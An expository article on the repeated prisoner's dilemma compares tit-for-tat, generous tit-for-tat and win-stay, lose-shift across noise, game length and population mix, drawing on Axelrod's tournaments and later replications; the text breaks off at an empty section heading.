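# How the success of tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift depends on the environment

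## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the rules compared

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both act selfishly than if neither does. The name comes from a story with many versions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with one in which a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the accomplice serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. Each robber does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating", because it helps the accomplice, and confessing "defecting".

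In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players face this choice many times, so each can respond to what the other has done. Biologists and social scientists use it as a standard model of how cooperation arises among self-interested parties, and much of their work compares simple rules for responding. Tit-for-tat (TFT) copies the partner's last move. Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) does the same but lets some defections pass. Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), often called Pavlov, repeats its last move if that move scored well and switches if it did not. TFT became famous through the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and Nowak and Sigmund made the case for WSLS in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (1993). As *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) points out,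 no rule is best against all partners, so the comparison always depends on the setting.

### Payoffs and the length of the game

Four numbers describe a single round. A player who defects on a cooperator receives T (the temptation), and the cooperator receives S (the sucker's payoff). Two cooperators receive R each (the reward), and two defectors receive P each (the punishment). The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

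T > R > P > S.

Defecting then pays more against a cooperator (T > R) and also against a defector (P > S), but both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection (R > P). For the repeated game theorists add a second condition:

2R > T + S.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player scores R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The payoffs must satisfy two conditions, T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. Without the second, two players could do better than steady cooperation by taking turns to exploit each other. Axelrod's values, T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, meet both conditions. Players who took turns would average 2.5 points a round, against 3 for players who always cooperated.

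Most of the mathematical studies since the 1990s, including *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, use a simpler version called the donation game. A cooperator incurs a cost c to give the partner a larger benefit b, and a defector incurs no cost and gives nothing. So T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c, and both conditions hold whenever b > c > 0. In this game, unlike the general one, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by exactly c, whatever the partner does. With Axelrod's numbers, a player gives up 2 points by cooperating with a cooperator and only 1 by cooperating with a defector, so a result for the donation game need not carry over to Axelrod's payoffs.

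The length of the game matters as much as the payoffs. If both players knew that round 100 was the last, neither would have a selfish reason to cooperate in it. Nothing done in round 99 could then affect round 100, so the reason to cooperate in round 99 would disappear too, and so on back to the start. Theorists usually avoid this by leaving the end open. After each round the same pair plays another with probability w, the continuation probability. The first round is certain, the second happens with probability w, the third with probability w², and so the expected number of rounds is

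L = 1 + w + w² + w³ + …

Multiplying the series L = 1 + w + w² + … by w removes its first term, so wL = L − 1 and L = 1/(1 − w). The expected number of rounds is 2 when w = 0.5, 10 when w = 0.9 and 100 when w = 0.99. The expected number of rounds remaining doesn't depend on how many have been played, so a pair with w = 0.9 that has reached its fiftieth round can still expect ten more, counting the current one.

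A player's expected total is the sum of each round's payoff multiplied by the chance that the round takes place. Two players who always cooperate can each expect R/(1 − w), which is 30 points with Axelrod's values and w = 0.9. Many papers take the limit w = 1, where the game never ends. Totals are then infinite, so these papers compare average payoffs per round.

### Six rules as four numbers

A rule for the repeated game can use the entire history of play. Memory-one rules use only the last round, which has four possible outcomes: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move written first. A memory-one rule therefore consists of an opening move and four probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome.

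| Rule | First move | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate (ALLC) | C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always defect (ALLD) | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | C | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| Win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim | C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GTFT answers a defection with cooperation with probability q, whose value varies between models. Boerlijst and colleagues use 1/3 with Axelrod's payoffs. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (Baek, Jeong and colleagues, 2016) uses 1 − c/b for the donation game, which is 2/3 if b is three times c. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) uses the name GTFT for any q above zero.

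In the first four rows, the entries after CC and DC are equal, as are those after CD and DD, because these rules depend only on the partner's last move. Such rules are called reactive. WSLS and Grim also depend on the player's own last move. WSLS cooperates after CC and DD, that is, whenever the two players made the same move. Grim cooperates until either player defects and then defects forever. Four numbers are enough to describe this because a Grim player who has defected is in DC or DD, and the rule defects after both. Only a mistaken cooperation can bring such a player back to CC.

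A rule is deterministic if all four of its entries are 0 or 1. There are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic memory-one rules, and the table contains five of them. The only other rule in the table, GTFT, is probabilistic.

Five rounds against ALLD, with Axelrod's payoffs, show how differently TFT and WSLS behave towards a partner who never cooperates.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
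| TFT's move | C | D | D | D | D | |
| TFT's payoff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| ALLD's payoff against TFT | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| WSLS's move | C | D | C | D | C | |
| WSLS's payoff | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ALLD's payoff against WSLS | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 17 |

Against ALLD, TFT loses the first round and then defects for the rest of the game. WSLS also loses the first round and switches to defection. Both players then get P, which WSLS also treats as a loss, so it switches back to cooperation and ALLD exploits it again. Over a long game, TFT's average approaches 1 point a round and WSLS's approaches 0.5. ALLD averages 3 points a round against WSLS, the same as two cooperators get from each other, because T + P = 2R in Axelrod's payoffs.

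### Two kinds of mistake

So far we have assumed that every player makes the move its rule prescribes and sees the partner's move correctly. Models with noise drop one or both assumptions. In an execution error, a player intends one move but makes the other. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), which deals with cooperation based on reputation, gives the example of someone who means to help but lacks the resources. In a perception error, the player makes the intended move but the partner sees the opposite one.

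Players agree about what happened after an execution error but not after a perception error, and this difference matters a great deal for some rules. A player using contrite tit-for-tat, a variant that Boerlijst and colleagues analyse, keeps track of who was at fault. After defecting by mistake, the player cooperates in the next round and accepts one retaliation, and then both cooperate again. But if a player wrongly believes that the partner has defected, the two disagree about who is at fault and go on punishing each other in turn.

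For some of the simpler rules, misreading the partner's last move has the same effect as making the wrong move by mistake. Either error makes a TFT or WSLS player do the opposite of what the rule prescribes, so equal rates of the two errors lead to the same four probabilities of cooperating. ALLC and ALLD ignore the partner's moves, so misreading cannot affect them. Misreading a cooperation can start Grim's retaliation, but no misreading can end it, whereas cooperating by mistake sometimes can.

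Baek and colleagues model execution errors by reversing each intended move with a small probability ε, so a cooperation probability p becomes (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p). With ε = 0.01, TFT changes from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01, 0.99, 0.01). Other models are asymmetric, such as the one in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, where execution errors turn cooperation into defection but never the reverse. Two papers that report the same error rate may therefore describe different amounts of noise.

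### From rules to average payoffs

Playing out games by hand becomes impractical once rules involve chance. But two memory-one rules playing each other form a Markov chain, a process that moves among a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. The states here are the four outcomes of a round. After CC, the chance of another CC is the product of the two players' probabilities of cooperating after CC. After CD, the first player uses its probability for CD and the second uses its probability for DC, because each player lists its own move first. There are sixteen such products, one for each pairing of a current outcome with a next one, and together they describe the whole game.

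Over many rounds the pair spends a certain share of its time in each outcome. Write these long-run frequencies as v(CC), v(CD), v(DC) and v(DD). The first player's average payoff per round is then

R·v(CC) + S·v(CD) + T·v(DC) + P·v(DD).

Because ALLD never cooperates, GTFT with q = 1/3 cooperates against it with probability 1/3 in every round after the first. The pair therefore spends a third of its rounds in CD and two thirds in DD. With Axelrod's payoffs, GTFT averages 0 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, about 0.67 points, and ALLD averages 5 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3, about 2.33. GTFT loses more to ALLD than TFT does, but less than WSLS does.

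Without mistakes, the long-run frequencies can depend on how the game began. Two TFT players who both open with cooperation always cooperate. If one opens with defection, they alternate between CD and DC, and if both do, they never cooperate. When every move has some chance of going wrong, any outcome can follow any other, and the chain settles into the same frequencies from any start. For this reason, *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* leaves the first move out of its description of a rule. This is valid only for infinitely repeated games. If w is below 1, the early rounds affect the average payoff, so the calculation must include the first move.

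### Populations and stability

The Markov chain gives the payoff of one rule against another. To find out which rules spread, researchers give each player in a large population a rule, pair the players at random and let those who earn more multiply. This can represent reproduction or imitation. In the simulations of Boerlijst and colleagues, each step multiplies a rule's share of the population by its average payoff and divides the result by the population's average payoff. Nowak has each player compare earnings with a randomly chosen role model. The player copies the role model's rule with probability one half if they earned the same, and with a higher probability if the role model earned more.

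Suppose half a population follows ALLC and half follows ALLD, with Axelrod's payoffs. ALLC averages 1.5 points a round, ALLD averages 3 and the population averages 2.25. Under the formula of Boerlijst and colleagues, ALLC falls from a half to a third of the population in one step. ALLD now meets fewer cooperators, so its average drops to 2.33. It still earns more than ALLC, so it continues to spread, and its average continues to fall towards 1. Theorists call this frequency dependence, meaning that a rule's earnings change with the share of the population following each rule, including its own.

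One place such a process might stop is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of rules where neither player can earn more if only that player changes rules. For example, two ALLD players are in Nash equilibrium, because a player who cooperates with a partner who always defects loses P − S in that round and gains nothing later.

Evolutionary stability is a stronger requirement and concerns a whole population. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff of rule X against rule Y. Rule X is evolutionarily stable if every other rule Y meets one of two conditions:

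- Y earns less against X than X does: E(Y, X) < E(X, X).
- Y earns the same against X, but X does better against Y than Y does against itself: E(Y, X) = E(X, X) and E(X, Y) > E(Y, Y).

The second condition covers newcomers that the residents cannot beat directly. TFT fails it because, without mistakes, ALLC and TFT always cooperate with each other and with themselves, so all four payoffs are equal and nothing stops ALLC from becoming more common by chance. Two TFT players can still be in Nash equilibrium if they expect to meet often enough. In an endless game without mistakes, no rule is evolutionarily stable, because different rules can earn the same long-run average payoff. Boerlijst and colleagues illustrate this with two rules that differ only in their first three hundred moves.

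ALLD passes the test in a game that may end when small execution errors are possible, because any rule that would ever try to cooperate with ALLD then does worse as a result. But the test assumes that newcomers are so rare that they almost never meet one another. Boerlijst and colleagues introduced each new rule at 0.11 per cent of the population, which was enough for it to gain slightly from meeting copies of itself, and their ALLD populations did not last.

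Four features of the environment can vary while the rules stay fixed. The first is noise, the rate and kind of mistakes. The second is the horizon, given by the continuation probability w. The third is the timing of moves. Both players choose at once in the examples above, but *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* also describes games in which they take strict turns and games in which chance decides who moves next. The fourth is the population mix, which other rules are present and in what shares. For example, in a long game without mistakes, TFT averages 3 points a round in a population of its own kind but only about 1 among players who always defect.

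## What Axelrod's tournaments showed, and how far the entrants decided the result

Axelrod's two tournaments had long matches, simultaneous moves and no noise. The population mix depended on which programs people sent in. TFT won both times. Other researchers have since reworked the scores, rerun the surviving programs and added new opponents, so we can estimate how much of TFT's success was due to the other entries.

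### The first tournament

Axelrod recruited the entrants for his first tournament, reported in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980), mainly from experts in game theory. They sent in fourteen programs, and he added RANDOM, which cooperates with probability one half in every round. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against RANDOM. Axelrod ran the schedule five times and ranked the programs by their average points per match. Each program in a match scores 600 points if both always cooperate and 200 if both always defect.

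Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted TFT, the simplest program. It won with an average score of 504, just ahead of an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi with 500. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) attributed most of the ranking to whether a program was "nice", meaning that it was never the first to defect, except perhaps in the last couple of rounds. The top eight programs were all nice and averaged between 472 and 504. None of the other entries were nice, and the best of them averaged 401. Nice programs scored about 600 against one another, and there were enough of them to raise each other's averages.

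Axelrod attributed the order of the eight nice programs, with TFT first, largely to two low-scoring entries, Downing and one by Graaskamp, which he called kingmakers. Downing estimated how often its partner cooperated after Downing cooperated and after Downing defected, then chose whatever promised the best long-run score. It began by assuming that its moves would not affect its partner's, so it defected in the first two rounds. TFT's replies led Downing to estimate that defection would lower its score, and the two then cooperated. Most of the other nice programs never recovered from the bad start.

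*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted TFT.) The table lists every pairing separately, so anyone can remove one program and recalculate the averages. The last two columns below give the averages with each kingmaker removed in turn.

| Entry | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Against RANDOM | Average | Average without Graaskamp | Average without Downing |
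|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 597 | 597 | 441 | 504 | 498 | 498 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 310 | 601 | 573 | 500 | 514 | 493 |
| Third-placed entry | 433 | 158 | 464 | 486 | 490 | 509 |

Tideman and Chieruzzi would have won if Graaskamp had stayed out, and the third-placed entry would have won if Downing had. A second copy of RANDOM would also have given Tideman and Chieruzzi the victory, by about 505 to 501, because TFT does poorly against partners that don't respond to it. TFT was clearly a strong program among these entrants, but any one of these three small changes would have put it in second place.

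Axelrod found at least three rules that would have won if anyone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. He had sent it to prospective entrants as a sample program. Another was Look Ahead, which had won a preliminary tournament and was available to most of the contestants. The third was a version of Downing's program that started with more optimistic assumptions about its partners. Axelrod concluded that even the experts had been too competitive and not forgiving enough.

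The entrants' knowledge of TFT also affected the field. Most had read that TFT came second in the preliminary tournament and first in a variant of that tournament, and many tried to improve on TFT in their own programs.

### The second tournament

Axelrod's second tournament, described in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980), had 62 entrants from six countries. Many were computer hobbyists, and they knew the results of the first tournament. With RANDOM, 63 programs took part. Axelrod announced that each round would be the last with probability 0.00346, so w was 0.99654 and the expected length of a match was about 289 rounds. But he drew five lengths beforehand and used them for every pair. He reported only four of them (63, 77, 151 and 308). Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, use his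 reported average of 151 to infer that the fifth was 156.

Anatol Rapoport submitted TFT again in the second tournament. Nobody else entered it, and it won again. Nice programs still did better, making up fourteen of the top fifteen but only one of the bottom fifteen. But easy forgiveness was a disadvantage against the second field, as it had not been against the first. Tit for two tats, which would have won the first tournament, came 24th. Two revised versions of Downing finished in the bottom half.

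Axelrod attributed the change to the lessons entrants had taken from his first report. Some had concluded that they would do better by being nice and forgiving, and 39 of the 62 entries were nice. Others had concluded that if everyone else would be nice and forgiving, they would do better by exploiting them. A program called Tester shows what happened when the two groups met. Tester defects in the first round and cooperates in the next two. If its partner has not retaliated by then, it defects in every other round for the rest of the match. Tester never defects twice in a row against tit for two tats, so tit for two tats always cooperates. Its score alternates between 0 and 3, an average of 1.5 points a round, while Tester averages 4. TFT retaliates in the second round, Tester responds by cooperating, and both then score 3 a round.

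Tester came only 46th, and Tranquilizer, a subtler exploitative program, came 27th. The exploiters lowered the scores of the forgiving programs but provoked too much retaliation to win. TFT did well partly because it gave up few points to either group.

From the two tournaments Axelrod derived an account of what makes a rule successful, which Knight and colleagues summarise as five properties:

- It is nice: it never defects first.
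- It is provocable: it retaliates when the partner defects.
- It is forgiving: it cooperates again once the partner does.
- It is not envious: it does not aim to score more than its partner.
- It is simple, so the partner can easily understand it.

TFT cannot outscore its partner. It defects only in the round after the partner has defected, so over a match it defects either as often as the partner or one time fewer. The scores are equal unless the partner defects in the last round, in which case TFT finishes T − S behind, which is 5 points with Axelrod's payoffs. TFT won the tournaments by having high-scoring matches, in which its partners scored at least as much as it did.

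Axelrod also tested whether a different mix of entrants would have changed the result. He constructed six hypothetical tournaments, each of which magnified the effect of a different type of rule from the second tournament. TFT won five and came second in the other. He called this a strong test of robustness, and it answers the concern that TFT won only because one group was over-represented. But all six tournaments used the same programs in different proportions, so they cannot show how TFT would do against rules that nobody had submitted. The same is true of his simulation of future rounds, in which successful rules became more common and TFT kept its lead.

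### Changing the format, the criterion and the payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues kept the programs and scores of the first tournament but decided the winner differently. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways. The highest scorer in each group went through to a final of three. TFT reached the final more often than any other program, in 42.1 per cent of the groupings, but won only 11.0 per cent of the tournaments. Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30.0 per cent, and the program that had originally come sixth won 24.8 per cent.

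The margins in the finals were tiny, even though this looks like a heavy defeat for TFT. Nice programs won 99.7 per cent of the tournaments, and they score almost the same against one another. Against TFT, Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 600 and TFT scored 595. Those totals fit 198 rounds of mutual cooperation, a defection by Tideman and Chieruzzi's program in round 199 and mutual defection in round 200. Their program gains nothing from the late defection, since 5 + 1 equals 3 + 3, but TFT loses 5 points. In one grouping that Rapoport and colleagues work through, TFT lost the final by only about a point. A program can defect like this only if it knows when the match will end, which the programs in the second tournament did not. The result therefore shows that the format can change the winner, but it is weak evidence that the other programs were better at sustaining cooperation.

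Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by the number of matches won. TFT had no wins and came last. Across all fifteen programs, the rank correlation between points and wins was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs and some noise, it was −0.45, so programs that beat more of their partners tended to earn fewer points. Which ranking matters more depends on what a player wants. In the game as usually defined, a player cares only about its own payoff.

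Rapoport and colleagues are more tentative about payoffs. They conjecture that TFT might lose a tournament with T = 200, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −200. These values still make a prisoner's dilemma, but one defection can outweigh a whole match of cooperation. If a partner cooperates with TFT for 199 rounds and defects in the last, TFT scores −1 instead of 200. They did not run this tournament, but they cite a 2011 simulation study by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

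### Running the second tournament again

Axelrod's code for the first tournament is lost, but the entrants' Fortran programs for the second survive. Knight and colleagues got them running on modern computers with very few changes and repeated the tournament 25,000 times, using the same five match lengths each time. Some programs make random choices, so the winner could vary from run to run.

TFT won 63 per cent of the runs. An entry by Otto Borufsen, known by its file name k42r, won 31 per cent, and seven other programs shared the rest. The average scores per round were close, 2.878 for TFT and 2.861 for k42r. Axelrod had matched each pair only five times, so a different set of random numbers could easily have produced a different winner.

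In the replication, 40 of the 63 programs changed rank, mostly by one to three places, but the original runner-up, Champion, fell to 12th. Knight and colleagues found that the surviving version of Champion failed to reset a counter between matches, and they corrected it. They could not establish whether the fault had affected Axelrod's results. TFT came first in every version of the replication they tried.

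k42r is itself a more elaborate TFT. It normally plays much as TFT does, but it has ways to escape from mutual defection and from alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the partner has cooperated, and it switches to defection if the partner seems random or very uncooperative. These additions were of little use in Axelrod's tournament, where k42r originally came third.

### Why a cooperative field suited tit-for-tat

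Programs in the reproduced tournament cooperated in 75 per cent of rounds on average. Only those in the bottom 14 per cent of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. The leading programs cooperated with one another in almost every round.

A field like this helps TFT in two ways. First, all nice programs score 3 a round against each other, so TFT loses nothing by never trying to exploit a partner. A cleverer program can do better than TFT only in the remaining matches. Second, many entrants designed their programs with TFT in mind. Axelrod noted that a program has to cooperate with TFT to do well against it, which raises TFT's score too. Even Tester, which was designed to test whether a partner could be exploited, stopped defecting as soon as TFT retaliated.

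The same field made TFT's weaknesses hard to see. In the first tournament TFT scored 441 against RANDOM, while Friedman, a program that played the Grim rule, scored 598. TFT kept cooperating each time RANDOM cooperated, even though RANDOM's moves did not depend on TFT's. This lowered TFT's overall score only a little because RANDOM was just one of fifteen opponents. In a field with many unresponsive players, it would have lowered the score a great deal.

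*Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2020) offers another explanation. It found that tournament winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player, and suggested that TFT did this automatically by copying its partners. This does not fit the later replication very well, because TFT cooperated in 92 per cent of rounds there, compared with an average of 75 per cent. TFT matches how often each partner cooperates with it, and partners who respond to retaliation cooperate more with TFT than with others.

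### Adding new entrants

If the 1980 field suited TFT, new opponents should weaken its position. Knight and colleagues tested this with 209 rules from Axelrod-Python, an open-source library of programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They added each possible set of one to four of these rules to the original 63, for a total of more than 78 million tournaments.

| Rules added | Number of tournaments | Won by TFT | Won by k42r |
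|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 72% | 27% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 61% | 37% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75% | 22% |

The figures do not fall steadily, and Knight and colleagues do not explain why. Nor are they directly comparable with the 63 per cent from the replication, which counts repeated runs of a single field, while these percentages count different sets of newcomers. The newcomers seldom won. An original entry won each of the 209 tournaments in which Knight and colleagues added one rule, and newcomers won less than 2 per cent of those in which they added four. Yet some of these rules beat every original entry in a larger field.

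That larger field contained all 272 rules. An evolved rule came first with 2.80 points a round, and the best of the original entries was k42r, in 16th place with 2.74. TFT was not in the top 16. The average rate of cooperation fell to 63 per cent. The leading rules cooperated with one another but appeared to exploit weaker opponents, and TFT cannot exploit an opponent.

A smaller change also moved TFT out of first place. Knight and colleagues added the rules from a 2012 tournament in which Stewart and Plotkin tested zero-determinant rules. These are memory-one rules that hold the two players' average payoffs in a fixed linear relationship. A generous zero-determinant rule won with 2.834 points a round, followed by k42r with 2.825, GTFT (q = 0.33) with 2.819 and TFT with 2.812. Cooperation stayed at about 73 per cent, so TFT can lose narrowly to more generous rules even in a cooperative field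 without noise.

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, varied the entrants much more widely. In each of 11,400 trials they drew between 3 and 195 rules at random from the library and ran four tournaments: one with a fixed number of rounds, one with noise, one with a random ending and one with both. Their main results use only the tournaments in which the noise and the chance of ending after each round were at most 10 per cent. That left 1,150 noisy tournaments, 1,134 with random endings and only 117 with both, so the results for noise and random endings together are the least secure.

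No rule did well in all four settings, and TFT did not make the top fifteen in any of them. Glynatsi and colleagues revised Axelrod's advice after finding that successful rules were often a little envious and could be complicated. Being nice helped in long matches or without noise, quick retaliation helped in short matches, and generosity helped in noisy ones.

These results also depend on the field. Ten of the top fifteen rules in the fixed-length tournaments came from a project that had used machine learning to train rules against many of the others in the library. As Glynatsi and colleagues acknowledge, it is no surprise that these rules did well. They had been trained against opponents they would later meet, much as Axelrod's second group of entrants had prepared for TFT.

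### Robust rule or unusual field?

Knight and colleagues describe TFT as robust in cooperative environments like the original tournament. In a blog post about the work, *A new preprint*, Knight argues that TFT's continued wins with one to four newcomers show that Axelrod's field suited it particularly well, not that it was a strong rule. He calls generalising from that field a mistake.

The evidence supports the first claim. TFT won most of the replications, five of Axelrod's six reweighted tournaments, and most of the tournaments with a few newcomers. But the original entries were the majority in all of these tests, making up 63 of the 67 programs even when there were four newcomers. The tests show that TFT's success did not depend on the exact proportions of the second tournament's field, but not that it would carry over to a different field. When the newcomers outnumbered the original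 entries, TFT lost its lead.

Knight is right that the win does not generalise by itself, but calling the field unusual requires some idea of a usual one. The 272 rules in the larger tournament are not a sample of any natural population. They include rules taken from published papers, contributed by volunteers and evolved by computers to win tournaments. A population of people who know one another's habits and expect retaliation might resemble the 1980 field more closely than the larger one. The tournaments show that the ranking changes with the field, but not which field best represents any particular setting outside them.

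Noise changed the ranking even with the original entrants. Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with a 1 per cent chance of reversing each move, and average cooperation fell from 75 to 65 per cent. TFT lost its lead and finished behind k42r, which came 10th. The new winner cooperated in 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 70 per cent for TFT. One mistaken defection can make two TFT-like programs take turns retaliating against each other, so having many of them in the field, which had helped TFT, now hurt it.

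Knight and colleagues caution that this test is not entirely fair to the original entrants. Axelrod's tournament rules did not mention noise, and many entrants would probably have added ways to recover from mistakes if they had expected it. Some of their programs still did well. In the 272-rule field, the best original entry came 5th with 1 per cent noise and 3rd with 5 per cent, up from 16th without noise.

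## How long the relationship must last for reciprocity to pay

In Axelrod's second tournament w was 0.99654, so a program that defected risked losing many rounds of cooperation. With a lower w a defector has less to lose, and below a certain threshold defecting scores higher than cooperating, even against a partner who will retaliate. TFT, Grim and WSLS punish defection differently, so the threshold differs between them.

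### The lowest w for each rule

Suppose that nobody makes mistakes and both players follow the same rule. All three rules begin with cooperation, so both players receive R in every round. A player who defects gains T − R at once but loses later, when the partner responds. The rule is a best reply to itself if the expected later loss is at least as large as the gain.

Grim is the simplest case. The partner defects forever after, and the best the defector can do is defect too, which yields P instead of R in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is w/(1 − w), so defection does not pay if

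(R − P) × w/(1 − w) ≥ T − R, or w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Against TFT the defector has a choice. Defecting forever has the same consequences as it does against Grim, so w must again be at least (T − R)/(T − P). But the defector can also return to cooperation straight away. The partner retaliates once, the defector receives S instead of R in that round, and then both cooperate again. This does not pay if

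w(R − S) ≥ T − R, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

TFT has to deter both plans, so its threshold is the larger of the two fractions. No other plan needs checking, because TFT responds only to the previous move. A player therefore faces the same choice whenever the partner is about to cooperate, and if defecting at one of these points raises the player's total score, defecting at all of them does too.

WSLS responds to a defection with a single round of punishment. The defector has received T and repeats the defection, while the partner has received S and switches to it. Both then receive P, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The defector has lost R − P in one round, so the condition is

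w(R − P) ≥ T − R, or w ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

Cooperating during the punishment round would only make things worse. The partner would receive T, treat it as a win and go on defecting.

| Rule | Lowest w | With T, R, P, S = 5, 3, 1, 0 | In the donation game | With b = 3, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | (T − R)/(T − P) | 1/2 | c/b | 1/3 |
| TFT | the larger of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S) | 2/3 | c/b | 1/3 |
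| WSLS | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | c/(b − c) | 1/2 |

With Axelrod's payoffs, always cooperating is a best reply to Grim if the game is expected to last at least two rounds, and to TFT if it is expected to last at least three. Between two and three expected rounds, TFT deters permanent defection but not occasional defection. At w = 0.6, for example, which gives 2.5 expected rounds, a player facing TFT can expect 7.5 points from always cooperating, 6.5 from always defecting and about 7.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation.

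Even in a game that never ends, WSLS only just removes the incentive to defect. A defection gains 2 points and loses 2 points one round later, so defecting is worthwhile if there is any chance that the next round won't happen. At w = 0.9, a player who always defects against WSLS can expect 31.05 points, compared with 30 from always cooperating.

WSLS needs a much shorter relationship in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, only two expected rounds, because the punishment takes away b − c = 2 points and the defection gains only 1. If b is less than twice c, though, the WSLS threshold for w exceeds 1 and no relationship is long enough. GTFT needs a higher w than TFT does because it leaves some defections unpunished.

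These thresholds determine only whether a player gains by defecting first. When both players use TFT, the partner usually does worse by retaliating than by forgiving. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, a TFT player who retaliates after the other defects once can expect about 26.3 points from then on, because the two take turns defecting. Forgiving would restore cooperation and yield an expected 30 points. Forgiving is better whenever w is above (T − R)/(R − S), so a relationship long enough for TFT to deter defection is also long enough to make retaliating worse than forgiving. Grim and WSLS avoid this problem. Defecting is the best response to a Grim player who will defect forever, and two WSLS players need a round of mutual defection to return to cooperation.

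### Why a long relationship does not guarantee cooperation

When w is above a rule's threshold, the rule can sustain cooperation between players who already follow it. But ALLD is also a best reply to itself, whatever w is. With Axelrod's payoffs and w = 0.9, two TFT players can expect 30 points each and two ALLD players 10 each, yet no player in either pair gains by switching alone. Moving from mutual defection to cooperation requires a large enough share of reciprocators, and the thresholds do not show how large that share must be.

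If the game is likely enough to continue, players can sustain almost any pattern of play that gives each of them an average payoff above P, by agreeing to withhold cooperation from anyone who departs from it. The average must be above P because a player can secure at least that much by always defecting. Zefferman (2013), in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation*, summarises this result, which is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it by the 1950s and 1960s and nobody is sure who first derived it.

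The pattern need not be fair. Suppose that Ann always cooperates and Bob defects in every other round, and that any departure from this leads to permanent mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs, Ann averages 1.5 points a round and Bob averages 4. If Ann defects, she gets only 1 point a round afterwards. She is most tempted to defect when both are due to cooperate, but even then she does better to keep cooperating if w is above about 0.84. Bob has no reason to depart from the pattern either. So when w is 0.9, equal cooperation, steady exploitation and mutual defection can all be sustained.

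Zefferman quotes Boyd's remark that we learn little from showing that reciprocity is an equilibrium when everything else is one too. That goes slightly too far, since the thresholds rule out cooperation in relationships that are too short. In longer relationships, what players do depends on what they expect of each other and on the population's history.

### When both players know the last round

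So far every round has had the same chance of being followed by another. Suppose instead that both players know the match will last exactly 200 rounds, as the entrants to Axelrod's first tournament did. Both then defect in round 200, which removes the reason to cooperate in round 199, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player ends up with 200 points, when each could have had 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

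For TFT to be a best reply to itself, every defection must put some later cooperation at risk. A defection in the last round of a fixed-length match doesn't, so TFT is not a best reply to itself in a match of exactly 200 rounds. It is in a game with w = 0.9, even though that game lasts only ten rounds on average.

Backward induction also requires each player to be sure that the other will follow the argument all the way back. Against a partner who plays TFT for all 200 rounds, the best plan is to cooperate for 199 rounds and defect in the last, which earns 602 points. Most of the leading entrants in the first tournament ignored the argument or followed it for only a step or two, as Tideman and Chieruzzi's program seems to have done against TFT.

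Axelrod hid the match lengths in his second tournament, which removed the known last round that starts the argument. As far as the entrants knew, defecting against TFT in any round gained 2 points and put 3 × 0.99654, or about 2.99, at risk in the next. Hiding the exact length would not have been enough if everyone had known an upper limit. With a limit of 308 rounds, for example, the entrants could have started the same argument from round 308.

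### When players cannot tell whether they will meet again

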